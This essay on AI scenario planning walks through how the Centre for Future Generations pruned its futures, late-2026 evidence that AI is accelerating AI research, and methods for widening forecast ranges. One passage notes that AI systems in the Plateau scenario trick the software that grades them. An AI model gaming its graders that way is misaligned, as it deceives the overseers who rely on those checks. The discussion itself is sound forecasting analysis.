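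The tools have improved a great deal since that trial. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. But research also involves waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers. If coding takes half of a project's time, doubling coding speed shortens the project by a quarter, which makes research only 1.33 times as fast. Staff may also misjudge their own speed. The AI 2027 team is watching for better studies because the date when AI takes over AI research affects its whole timeline. The team doubts that the evidence available by the end of 2026 will settle whether this happens in 2027.

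## Where futures drop out while a set is being built

The UK scenarios for 2030 used sensible drivers, but none matched the situation by 2026, when AI was very capable and few firms used it. Gaps like this can appear when a team cuts a long list of possible futures down to a few. Most teams don't publish the long list, but the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its working, so we can follow its scenario set from start to finish.

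*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the finished set of five scenarios, written mainly for policymakers. The team started in August 2024, stopped adding new events in April 2025 and published in July.

### From 25 factors to ten endings

The team first listed 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. If each factor is either present or absent, 25 of them give about 34 million combinations (2²⁵). The team kept nine as drivers, each with a yes-or-no definition:

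- AI agents can reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps.
- AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse of AI.
- Developers have a reliable way to make AI share their goals, even when people can no longer judge its work.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all the others.
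- Anyone can download at least one very large model.
- The US and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other in AI.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

The team dropped the other 16 because it thought they either acted through these nine or followed from them. A global recession, for example, would matter mainly by making it harder to raise money for bigger models. This is a sensible way to choose drivers, because when two drivers always move together, including both adds only contradictory combinations.

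Some of these cuts were harmless. The US election of November 2024 was over before the set came out. A Chinese move against Taiwan was dropped as a driver but is still part of the plot in one ending, Hot War.

Dropping job losses and the number of users did more harm. The team treated both largely as results of what AI can do, so no driver separates a future in which very capable AI replaces many workers from one in which it replaces few. The UK office's first set had the same problem.

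Nine yes-or-no drivers have 512 combinations (2⁹). The team looked at them in pairs and triplets, and described four kinds that it removed:

| Combination removed | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to make AI share its developers' goals | Less relevant | 384 |
| US-China state rivalry without automated AI research | Implausible | 320 |
| One developer a year ahead and a narrow US lead over China, with no international agreement | Impossible | 280 |
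| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Less relevant | 210 |

The two rules about automated research involve three drivers, and five of the eight combinations of those drivers survive. Seven of eight survive the rule about a developer a year ahead, and three of four survive the rule about open models. That leaves 512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210. (The team's label for the open-model pairing contradicts its explanation, but the count is the same either way.)

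Most of the combinations that were cut described slower progress. Half of the original 512 had no automated AI research, compared with only 42 of the remaining 210. This left the team with much less variety to draw on when it wrote about slower progress. Automated research appears in 80% of the remaining combinations, but that doesn't mean the team gave it an 80% chance, because the combinations aren't equally likely.

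Even 210 is too high a count of the futures worth considering. The four rules still allow futures in which AI triples the speed of AI research but can't reliably do a five-step office task. That pairing seems very unlikely, and 84 of the 210 combinations include it.

The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, or one for every 21. This was the largest cut in proportion, and the team explained it in the least detail. The team first picked the situations it thought a policymaker most needed to see, such as US-China rivalry turning into conflict. For each one, it asked whether changing another driver, such as the availability of open models, would make a real difference to decisions. If not, it didn't write a separate story.

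The storylines changed further as experts commented on them. In the published version, CFG places five scenarios on its two-axis grid and gives each two endings.

### Judging the future by today's beliefs

The combination that the team removed as impossible could occur if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone else. The leading American developer would then be behind, and therefore less than a year ahead of China, so both drivers would be present. They contradict each other when the company a year ahead is American. The team probably excluded the Chinese case by mistake, because its explanation of the rule also misstates its own definition of a narrow lead. A Chinese lead of more than a year looks unlikely for now, so the mistake may not matter much, but the team removed that future without discussing it.

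The team chose the rule about state rivalry deliberately, because it thought governments would probably not make AI a national security priority unless AI was rapidly speeding up its own development. We can compare this judgement with late 2026 by asking how close the world has come to the combination the team ruled out, in which governments give AI that priority without such a rapid speed-up.

The best evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the researchers estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was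 much of the reason.

The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubling of the overall pace can't be compared directly with the driver's threshold of three, because the driver doesn't quite measure overall pace. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only the methods have sped up, the methods must be improving three times as fast for overall progress to double, since the average of three and one is two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this reasoning and puts the speedup in methods at two to three times. Researchers also need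 computers for their experiments, which AI doesn't speed up in the same way, so she thinks their own work may be going ten times as fast.

The driver refers to the whole research process, so the speedup in methods is probably the fairest measure. That speedup is at or just below the threshold, and it is above AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2026, which had looked too high in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the latest findings several months ahead of AI 2027.

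Whether the state rivalry driver has been met also has no clear yes-or-no answer. Investments of more than $10 billion, the nationalisation of companies or a far-reaching partnership between government and industry would each meet it. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Chow (2026), in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*, describes the wider overhaul of science funding as an attempt to counter China.

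*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that AI and chip companies have since put $2.4 billion of tools and computing credits into a consortium for the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science. Together these sums are below $10 billion, though the consortium is arguably a far-reaching partnership. The driver also requires a Chinese project of the same kind, and its definition specifies that the aim is decisive strategic advantage, which a science programme is not obviously seeking.

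Late 2026 is therefore close to the excluded combination but doesn't clearly match it. The team's reason for the exclusion has held up less well than the exclusion itself. The US was already using export controls to slow China's progress in AI before anyone thought that AI was speeding up its own development much. Özcan and colleagues themselves write that an arms-race narrative "dominated early 2025". Governments can act on what they fear a rival will achieve, even if they turn out to be wrong. A race for a technology that then disappoints could still waste money and bring a conflict over Taiwan closer. In the Plateau scenario, where progress stalls, the talk of an arms race fades instead.

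The yes-or-no definitions also don't show how near the world is to a threshold. AI that makes research 2.9 times as fast counts as a no, the same as AI that has no effect on it, and AI that makes research a hundred times as fast counts the same as AI that triples its speed. The team partly made up for this by giving yearly figures for each scenario, but only after choosing which combinations to keep.

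Some published advice recommends judging scenarios by current beliefs. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) tell writers of scenarios about AI and national security to aim for a "minimal rewrite of the future" and to avoid major disruptions to technological trends. They suggest leaving out, for example, machine learning methods that don't yet exist and the assumption that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a point of runaway technological change. In November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Anyone who had followed the advice strictly in 2020 would have struggled to include this development, even though it falls short of a singularity.

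Their advice has a good reason behind it, since exotic scenarios can crowd out ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite an example from RAND, where scenario planning began. In 1960, 90% of its nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for surprise attacks encouraged the US to keep its weapons ready to launch immediately, which made an accidental war more likely. But the problem was that nearly every scenario started this way. Using a surprise attack in one scenario out of ten would have left plenty of room for more likely kinds of war.

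### Cutting what seems less relevant

The Centre for Future Generations removed two kinds of future because they seemed less useful to policymakers. One kind was slow futures in which developers have no reliable way to make AI share their goals. The team reasoned that without automated research, AI is less likely to become powerful enough for its goals to be a serious danger. Leaving out these futures probably did little harm to the set.

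Taken literally, this leaves only slow futures in which they have solved that problem, even for AI systems whose work people can't judge. The published Plateau scenario suggests otherwise, because its AI systems often learn to trick the software that grades them. The team seems to have stopped tracking this driver in slow futures rather than assumed a solution. That is a reasonable way to save space, as long as AI can't do serious harm before it can triple the speed of research.

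Removing the futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse was a greater loss. The team defined such misuse as causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, or shifting election results by more than 3%. It left these futures out because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, even though it did not think a future without such misuse was unlikely.

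Someone deciding whether to ban powerful open models needs to see scenarios where the models cause a catastrophe and scenarios where they don't. A ban might prevent a catastrophe, but if there wouldn't have been one, it takes cheap and useful tools away from people for little benefit. If the models lead to disaster in every scenario that includes them, a ban will look good in all of those scenarios.

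One of the endings, A Bright Winter, partly fills this gap. In it, people widely use cheap open models and nothing terrible happens, but progress has stalled and most of the open models are older or smaller.

Teams that want to help governments prepare tend to prefer futures in which something goes wrong. The UK office left out largely favourable futures for a similar reason. Commissioners can also decide which futures are relevant before the work starts, as the British energy modellers recalled. A set chosen this way can show whether a policy would prevent harm, but it is much less useful for judging whether the policy would be needlessly expensive.

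### A limit of ten

The team wanted at most about ten scenarios, to avoid overwhelming readers. Each scenario is a year-by-year story, and few officials would finish 210 of them.

Ten stories can't show every combination of nine yes-or-no drivers, since even four drivers have 16 combinations. But ten stories are more than enough to show, for every pair of drivers, both present, both absent, and each one without the other.

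Six scenarios can be enough to show every pair of nine drivers in all four combinations of present and absent. All nine drivers are absent in the first scenario, and each is present in three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three scenarios from five, so each driver can have a different three. Any two drivers are then both absent in the first scenario. They are both present at least once, because two groups of three can't fit into five scenarios without overlapping. And since the groups differ, each driver is also present at least once without the other.

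Some of the six scenarios would be absurd, so a real set would need a few more. Still, state rivalry without automated research combines only two conditions, and so does having powerful open models without large-scale misuse. The published set has ten endings, so it could have included both. The team had to choose because the number of scenarios was limited, but it decided what to leave out by judging plausibility and relevance.

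The endings are also less varied than ten separate stories would be. When several scenarios began in a similar way, the team used the same text for each until an event separated them. This saves work and helps readers see what causes the futures to diverge. But if the shared opening is wrong, every scenario that uses it contains the same error.

This has already happened to Plateau, a scenario by Özcan and colleagues in which AI progress levels off by late 2026 because developers run short of training data and investment. That slowdown didn't occur, and by then AI was solving famous mathematics problems. AI could still hit a technical limit in 2028, at a much higher level of ability, but both of Plateau's endings start from the earlier slowdown, so a planner would have to rewrite the opening to cover that case.

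A common starting story may also make scenario writers less imaginative, if they treat it as the normal course of events and change it only slightly. The evidence for this is weaker. Montgomery and Nelson warn that people who receive several scenarios often anchor on one, but they are describing decision-makers who use scenarios, not the people who write them. In the quiz experiments, anchoring on a best guess wasn't the main reason ranges were too narrow. The American energy outlooks are the closest real case, but the agency meant to test only a few assumptions at a time.

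### Why reviewers miss the gaps

The team asked experts to look for gaps in its drafts, but such gaps may be hard to spot. In a classic experiment, people who read a list of possibilities barely noticed when some of the main ones were missing.

In an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches (described again in a later chapter, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein 1980, in *Facts vs. Fears*). The tree covered reasons a car might not start. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches plus one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. Each student estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch shown.

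The students with the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, the ignition system or mischief, and another 8 to other problems. A group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "other". They put 14 there and assigned most of the difference to the battery and the fuel system, which were on their tree. The group whose tree lacked the other three branches put 23 under "other" when they should have put 61.

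The instructions had warned everyone that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but this had little effect. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that the car would fail to start. If scenario sets work the same way, leaving out several kinds of AI accident may make accidents in general seem less likely.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics' results were a little better than that. Those who saw the full tree put 38 of every 100 failures under the three branches that the other group couldn't see. The group with the shortened tree put about 16 more failures per 100 under "other" than the full-tree group did, so they accounted for roughly 40%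 of what was missing, compared with 16% for students with the same shortened tree. The groups were small, with 13 mechanics in one and 16 in the other, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on which branches they see. Nobody checked the answers against real breakdowns, so it doesn't show that the full tree led to accurate estimates. Listing a minor cause such as mischief may have made the students with the full tree overestimate it. But the missing branches included major causes, such as the battery in one version and the ignition in the other, so overestimating minor causes is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

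*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people overlook causes missing from a fault tree mainly because causes they can't see don't come to mind. Uncertainty about which category a cause belonged in made this worse. The paper also tested whether people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, and found no sign that this contributed. Telling expert reviewers to be more sceptical of a draft is therefore unlikely to help much. They would probably find more gaps if they wrote down the futures they could think of before reading it.

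The comments the Centre for Future Generations received fit this pattern. In the first draft, the arms race always led to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, and the team added this as a second ending. The change improved a story the reviewers already had in front of them. The team's account mentions no reviewer who asked for rivalry without automated research, although some may have done so.

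The choice of reviewers also matters. The team consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, and left out people from AI companies to stay independent of commercial interests. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was also one of four scenario projects the team used as models. In a field this small, qualified reviewers who hadn't worked on another set would be hard to find, and excluding those who had would have lost a lot of knowledge.

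The team borrowed numbers from AI 2027 as well as stories. It generally used AI 2027's estimates of available computing power as the upper limit for its own yearly figures. In its fastest scenario, the computing power used for the largest model initially grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, barely above the 3.4 in AI 2027. If AI 2027's estimates are too low, the whole range in the later set is probably too low as well.

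## Working out how wide the set should be

Planners who know how often past ranges contained the outcome can work out a widening factor, the number by which they must multiply the width of those ranges to reach a chosen hit rate. For a hit rate of 90%, the records of quiz answers, population projections and energy scenarios give factors from about 2.4 to more than 9.

### From a hit rate to a widening factor

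The simplest calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the ranges are centred in the right place. On a bell curve, 50% of outcomes fall within 0.674 standard deviations of the middle and 90% fall within 1.645. If a set's ranges contained the outcome half the time, they have to be about 2.4 times as wide (1.645/0.674) to contain it 90% of the time. A range of 40 to 60, for example, becomes roughly 26 to 74.

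The same calculation works for any hit rate:

| Record | Hit rate | Standard deviations from middle to end | Factor for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' ranges in many quiz studies | 50% | 0.674 | 2.4 |
| Students and IT professionals | 40% | 0.524 | 3.1 |
| Finance chiefs on the stock market | 36% | 0.468 | 3.5 |
| US energy outlooks | 14% | 0.176 | 9.3 |

Only the actual hit rate matters here, not the confidence that people stated.

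The calculation divides by a number that shrinks towards zero as the hit rate falls, so a low hit rate gives a very uncertain factor. Suppose ten of a planner's 20 independent outcomes fell inside their ranges. The true hit rate could easily be from 39% to 61%, which puts the factor between 1.9 and 3.2. If only about three of the 20 fell inside, the factor could easily be from 6 to 21.

Off-centre ranges matter less than one might expect. Suppose every range is too low by one standard deviation and half of them still contain the outcome. They then have to be made about 2.2 times as wide to contain 90% of outcomes, slightly less than before, because many of the misses are just above the top end. But half of the extra width is added at the bottom, where it does little good. Assuming a bell curve is more dangerous than assuming that the ranges are centred.

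### Shlyakhter's safety factor

In the early 1990s Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, measured how often official projections had missed and by how much. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), he used two large sets of projections. The first was the United Nations' 1972 projections of each country's population in 1985. The second was projections of 1990 energy use and production from the US *Annual Energy Outlook*, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each outlook covered about 180 sectors of the economy.

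Every projection had a low, a middle and a high value. Shlyakhter divided each error by the half-range, which is the distance from the middle value to one end, and treated that distance as one standard deviation. If the middle value was 100, the high value was 105 and the outcome was 115, the projection had missed by three half-ranges. This method treats the published range as a 68% range, which is generous to the forecasters, since publishers usually present low and high values as bounds that should contain most outcomes.

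If errors followed a bell curve, 5% of them would be larger than two half-ranges. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports that almost half are that large on the curve that fits the population and energy records. The energy projections made in 1987 were more accurate than those made in 1983, as one would expect, since they looked fewer years ahead. But their ranges were also narrower, so they missed by about as many half-ranges.

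Shlyakhter's explanation was that forecasters misjudge their uncertainty by different amounts for different quantities. Suppose the half-range is equal to the true standard deviation for half of a set's ranges, and only a fifth of it for the other half. The first group contains the outcome 68% of the time and the second 16%, so the overall hit rate is 42%. For that hit rate, the bell-curve calculation gives a factor of 3.0. Widening every range by that factor captures almost all of the first group's outcomes but still misses many of the second group's. To reach 90% overall, the second group has to reach 80%, which takes a factor of 6.4.

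In place of two groups, Shlyakhter assumed a continuous spread, in which the true standard deviation is never smaller than the stated one but is often several times larger. A single number, *u*, sets how much larger it tends to be. When *u* is zero, the errors follow a bell curve. When *u* is one or more, the chance of missing by more than *x* half-ranges is roughly

exp(−*x* / (0.7*u* + 0.6))

for *x* of three or more. Measurements in nuclear and particle physics gave a *u* of about 1, and the population and energy projections gave about 3.

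When *u* is 3, the bottom of the fraction is 2.7. The chance of a miss falls to 10% when *x* is 2.7 × ln 10, or 6.2, so the range has to be about six times as wide to reach a 90% hit rate. Shlyakhter's graph of the energy record uses a *u* of 3.4, which gives a factor of about 7. The full version of his formula implies that about 30% of outcomes fall inside the published range when *u* is 3. The bell-curve calculation would give a factor of only 4.3 from that 30%.

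The papers recommend a smaller number. In *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, Shlyakhter and Kammen multiply the UN's ranges by 4.1 to get 95% ranges. They read from their curve that 95% of errors are within 8.2 half-ranges (the formula gives 8.1), then divide by 1.96 because they assume that newer projections are already meant as 95% ranges. They describe this improvement in the forecasts as something to hope for, and offer no evidence that it had happened. In their example, the UN's range for France in 2005 widens from about 58.0–59.7 million people to 55.2–62.1 million. The UN's 1972 projection for France in 1985 had missed by 5.3 half-ranges, so a factor of 4.1 would have been too small to cover the error, while 6.2 would have been enough.

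### The cases Shlyakhter left out

Even the factor of six comes from data that excludes the worst misses. The UN made projections for 164 countries, and Shlyakhter and Kammen dropped the 31 that missed by ten half-ranges or more, some by up to 300. (One of the later papers kept only 114 countries, without explaining the difference.) The 31 dropped countries are 19% of the total, so the ranges would have had to be widened by a factor of more than ten to include the outcomes for 90% of all the countries.

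Some of the omissions are easy to defend, because a forecast may have been right if the government falsified its census. But in other countries the population changed because refugees fled a war, and a planner would want to be ready for that. Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, says such cases can be treated as the use of a wrong model. In other words, the projections left out a kind of event, and a planner who multiplies their range will at best include the right number without having considered the war.

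He also dropped 144 of the 544 energy projections, all of which had missed by more than 100 half-ranges. Hammitt and Shlyakhter later analysed 382 of the remaining projections and found that 67 of them (17.5%) had still missed by more than ten half-ranges. With *u* at 3, the formula puts only 2.5% of errors that far out. It therefore underestimates how often extreme misses occur, though it describes ordinary ones well.

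The agency can miss by 100 half-ranges without being wildly wrong about energy if its low and high values are almost the same. If a projection runs from 99.9 to 100.1 and the outcome is 110, it has missed by 100 half-ranges, although the error is only 10%. This can easily happen when the scenarios vary economic growth and the oil price, and neither has much effect on the quantity being projected. Multiplying such a range is pointless. A planner should replace it with one built from past percentage errors, as in the bell-curve method that did well on the later energy outlooks.

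The value of *u* is less certain than the repeated "about 3" suggests. *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development* (Shlyakhter and Kammen, 1992) also found a *u* of about 3 for the population projections, but it treated the UN's range as a 50% range. A standard deviation is then about 1.5 times half the range, so the same *u* would call for a factor of about 9.

The 1992 paper also reports a more encouraging result, from 69 pooled forecasts of American energy demand in 2000 by environmentalists, the power industry and government agencies. Measured against the spread of the pooled forecasts, the errors gave a *u* of only about 1. A planner who had drawn a 90% range from that spread would need to widen it by a factor of about 1.8. This fits the British experience that rival teams' sets together cover much more than any one team's set. However, the test came before 2000, so it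 used an average of eight forecasts from 1990 in place of the actual outcome, and those forecasts may have shared errors of their own.

Later work on scientific measurements supports the general pattern. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields, and counted how often two measurements of the same quantity disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties allow. On a bell curve, 95% of the disagreements would be within 1.96 standard uncertainties. Reaching 95% took 2.5 standard uncertainties for the best-understood subatomic particles, 3.5 in medical research, and 9.0 in studies where many laboratories measured the same sample. The laboratories in those last studies didn't know what answer to expect, so they couldn't steer towards it. Extreme disagreements were also more common than a curve like Shlyakhter's would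 predict, which is another reason to distrust a factor that depends on leaving them out.

### What a few scenarios can cover

A team that has no past record can still ask how much of the possible range a handful of scenarios is likely to include. If the team's *n* scenarios and the eventual outcome are all random draws from the same distribution, the chance of a hit is the same as when someone builds a range from *n* recalled cases:

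(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. For five independent drivers at once, the chance is this number to the fifth power:

| Scenarios | Chance of a hit on one driver | On five independent drivers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 60% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 37% |
| 19 | 90% | 59% |
| 95 | 98% | 90% |

Few readers would finish 95 scenarios, so a team can't get good coverage by writing down whatever futures come to mind. The coverage figures may also be too high for such a team, because its scenarios will probably be more alike than the possible outcomes are. If both follow a bell curve and the scenarios vary only half as much as the outcomes, the range of four scenarios will contain the outcome on one driver about 37% of the time, instead of 60%.

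A team can do much better by choosing its extremes on purpose instead of leaving them to chance. For one driver, two scenarios give a 90% hit rate if the actual value has a 5% chance of falling below the low one and a 5% chance of rising above the high one. The same few scenarios can also do this for several drivers, as long as each driver is at its low end in one scenario and at its high end in another.

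To have a 90% chance of being right about five independent drivers at once, a team needs a range for each driver that has a 98% chance of containing the true value. On a bell curve, that range extends 2.3 standard deviations on either side of the middle, which makes it about 1.4 times as wide as a 90% range. If the team's original ranges contain the true value only half the time, they need to be 3.4 times as wide, compared with 2.4 times to reach 90% on a single driver. The drivers in an AI set aren't independent, so the ranges can be somewhat narrower than this.

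The advantage of choosing extremes depends on knowing roughly where the 5% points are. People who give ranges that are too narrow will put these points too close to the middle. A widening factor tries to correct this error.

### An example with computing power

The Centre for Future Generations gave each of its AI scenarios a growth rate for the computing power used in the largest training run. The lowest initial rate is 2.5 times a year, in Plateau, and the highest is 3.5 times, in Take-off. If those rates held for five years, the largest run would grow 98-fold in Plateau and 525-fold in Take-off, a roughly fivefold difference.

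Suppose, purely for illustration, that ranges like this one contain the outcome half the time. Growth compounds, so a planner should widen the range by ratios instead of adding the same amount to each end:

1. Find the middle, which is the square root of 2.5 × 3.5, or 2.96.
2. Divide the top by the middle. The answer, 1.18, is the ratio between the middle and each end.
3. Raise this ratio to the power of the widening factor. With a factor of 2.44, it becomes 1.51.
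4. Divide and multiply the middle by 1.51, which gives about 2.0 and 4.5.

The range for yearly growth now runs from 2.0 to 4.5 times, which may not look like a big change. After five years, though, the two ends are about 60 times apart. The larger factors give stranger results:

| Widening factor | Yearly growth | Gap between the ends after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 to 3.5 times | 5-fold |
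| 2.4 | 2.0 to 4.5 times | 60-fold |
| 6.2 | 1.04 to 8.4 times | More than 30,000-fold |
| 9.3 | 0.6 to 14 times | About 6 million-fold |

With the last factor, the range for the largest training run extends from shrinking by about 40% a year to growing 14-fold a year. That range is too wide to plan with, and the top of it is physically absurd.

Even the range of 2.0 to 4.5 may be too high at the top. The Centre put the largest training run of 2024 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and took as its upper limit Epoch AI's estimate that runs of up to 10²⁹ will probably be feasible by 2030. Growth of 4.5 times a year would reach about eight times that limit by 2029. Shlyakhter recognised that widened ranges can lead to absurd conclusions, and recommended trimming them where outside knowledge rules something out. A team could therefore lower the top end to what it thinks power stations and chip factories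 can support, and explain why, but it would have no reason to raise the bottom end as well.

The Centre did not offer 2.5–3.5 as a 90% range. It chose the growth rates to suit the stories and decided against giving its scenarios likelihoods. Its full projections also spread out faster than the constant rates suggest, because growth slows each year, and slows more in Plateau than in Take-off. If the amount by which the annual growth factor exceeds one shrinks by 30% a year in Plateau and 10% a year in Take-off, the two are about 14 times apart after five years. Widening that gap by a factor of 2.4 on the same scale makes it about 600-fold, compared with 60-fold under constant rates. A planner therefore has to decide whether to widen the range of growth rates or the range of final computing power before applying the factor.

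Percentages need another scale. If a team expects AI to score between 80% and 95% on a test, widening the range by a factor of 2.4 in the ordinary way gives a top score of 106%. Working with odds avoids this. A score of 80% means four right answers for every wrong one, and 95% means 19. Widening the 4-to-19 range by the same four steps and converting back to percentages gives scores from 57% to 98%.

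### What too much width costs

Statisticians compare ranges using the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, so lower is better. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the range is 40 to 60 and the outcome is 55, the score is 20. If the outcome is 65, the score is 20 + (20 × 5), or 120. A wider range of 26 to 74 scores 48 in both cases.

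The number 20 comes from the 5% chance that a 90% range leaves at each end. Moving an end out by one unit always adds one to the score, but it also subtracts 20 if the outcome is further out. The move lowers the average score as long as the chance of such an outcome is above one in 20. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest average score by giving a range with exactly 5% beyond each end.

On a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the ideal 90% range has an average score of 4.1. A range half as wide averages 6.3 and a range twice as wide averages 6.6, so by this measure doubling the width is about as bad as halving it. A planner who applies the wrong factor can make a set worse than it was. The following average scores, on the same scale, are for two sets, one whose ranges really had a 50% hit rate and one whose ranges really had a 14% hit rate:

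| Widening factor applied | Score if the hit rate was 50% | Score if the hit rate was 14% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| 2.4 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 12.1 | 4.1 |

A factor of 2.4 improves both sets. A factor of 9 is ideal for the second set but makes the first much worse than leaving it unchanged. A factor of about 4 has the best average for someone who thinks the two hit rates are equally likely.

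A wider set would be better if errors have fatter tails than a bell curve, or if a miss would have unusually serious consequences. The penalty of 20 depends only on the chosen confidence level, not on how much harm a miss would do to people. For a 99% range the penalty is 200. A team planning for an AI accident that could kill many people might reasonably choose that range, but a team forecasting next year's sales of AI software probably shouldn't.

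Narrow ranges also make further research look less useful than it is. If planners believe a range, they have little reason to pay for a better forecast. Hammitt and Shlyakhter calculated the value of perfect information about the energy quantities, assuming that losses grow with the square of the error. The true value was 668 times what someone would have calculated by trusting the published ranges and assuming a bell curve. Without the 67 largest misses, it was still about 15 times as high. They point out that this is not a general rule, because overconfidence can make information look too valuable in some decisions. It tends to make information look less valuable than it is when losses rise steadily with the uncertain quantity, as they often do in risk analysis.

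The score doesn't account for how readers react to a wide range. They may find it too vague to use, or treat an extreme scenario as the expected one, as many studies did with RCP8.5. Clearly marking the middle is therefore more important in a wide set than in a narrow one.

### Choosing a factor for AI

Shlyakhter's *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994) advises choosing the historical record that most resembles the forecast, but acknowledges that the available records are usually only partly relevant. AI has no long record of its own. Three of the five ranges that Todd published for AI progress contain the outcome so far. A forecaster whose ranges had a 30% hit rate would get three or more out of five about one time in six, and one whose ranges had a 90% hit rate would get three or fewer about one time in twelve. These five results are therefore compatible both with needing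 no widening and with needing to widen the ranges by a factor of four.

The factor of 9 from the energy outlooks is probably too large for most AI sets, because AI scenarios usually change many assumptions at once, unlike the agency's sensitivity runs. An AI set that consists of one forecast with small variations is more like the outlooks and may need a factor of that size. At the other extreme, total world emissions have stayed within the range of the climate scenarios published since 1992 without any widening. The designers of those scenarios deliberately looked for very different futures, which AI teams often do too, but emissions also change much more slowly than AI does.

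Shlyakhter's factor of 6 has the advantage of being based on how far projections missed, so it allows for fat tails. But it depends on treating the half-range as one standard deviation and on leaving out many cases. It also comes from projections of population, which changes slowly and has centuries of data behind it. The same factor is unlikely to be right for the length of task that an AI agent can complete.

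Widening the ranges by a factor of 2.4 seems a sensible starting point when a set's authors chose its extremes with care. A hit rate of around 50% in many laboratory studies supports this factor, and the scores above suggest that it does little harm if the ranges' true hit rate was lower. A factor of about 4 is a reasonable hedge when the authors gave the range little thought, or when missing the outcome would have very serious consequences. A larger factor makes sense only for quantities that hardly vary across the set, and for those it is better to choose a new range than to multiply the old one.

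Widening every range in a set by the same factor is also too crude. Recent forecasts of AI's effect on jobs were about right, while forecasts of its mathematical ability were far too low. A team that used one factor for both could easily make its range for jobs too wide and its range for mathematics too narrow.

Any factor can also go out of date. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared energy forecasts with data from 1952 to 2015 and, according to ENN's *U.S. Energy Market Has Become More Unpredictable in Recent Decades*, concluded that the American energy market had become harder to predict. A factor based on the calmer years would have been too small later, even for the same country and industry. AI could also become harder to predict if it starts to speed up its own development, and past forecasts would give little warning of how much larger the errors might become.

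Shlyakhter therefore wanted analysts to work out their range by the usual method, then apply the safety factor and state it clearly so that readers could undo it. He also thought that in many situations the experts themselves should build the factor into their ranges, because a default number doesn't reflect what they know about the particular case.

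## Asking experts for ranges that are wide enough

Shlyakhter wanted experts to build the safety factor into their own ranges, but asking for a 90% range isn't enough to make most people do this. Psychologists have therefore tried other questions. Most of these raise the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value, but often only by making the ranges wider, which a planner could do with a widening factor. A new question is better than a widening factor if it also moves ranges closer to the true values or adds width where it is most needed.

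### Spreading 100% over bins

In Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, people fill in a form that covers every possible value:

1. The researcher divides all the possible values into bins. For a temperature in Pittsburgh, the nine bins were "below 40°F", seven steps of ten degrees, and "110°F or above".
2. The forecaster gives each bin a probability, which can be zero. The total must be 100%.
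3. The researcher starts with the most probable bin and adds its neighbours, the more probable one first, for as long as the total stays at or below 90%.
4. From the next bin, the researcher takes only the share needed to reach exactly 90%.

The forecaster never has to work out what a 90% range is. In three experiments, these ranges contained the truth more often than ordinary 90% ranges did:

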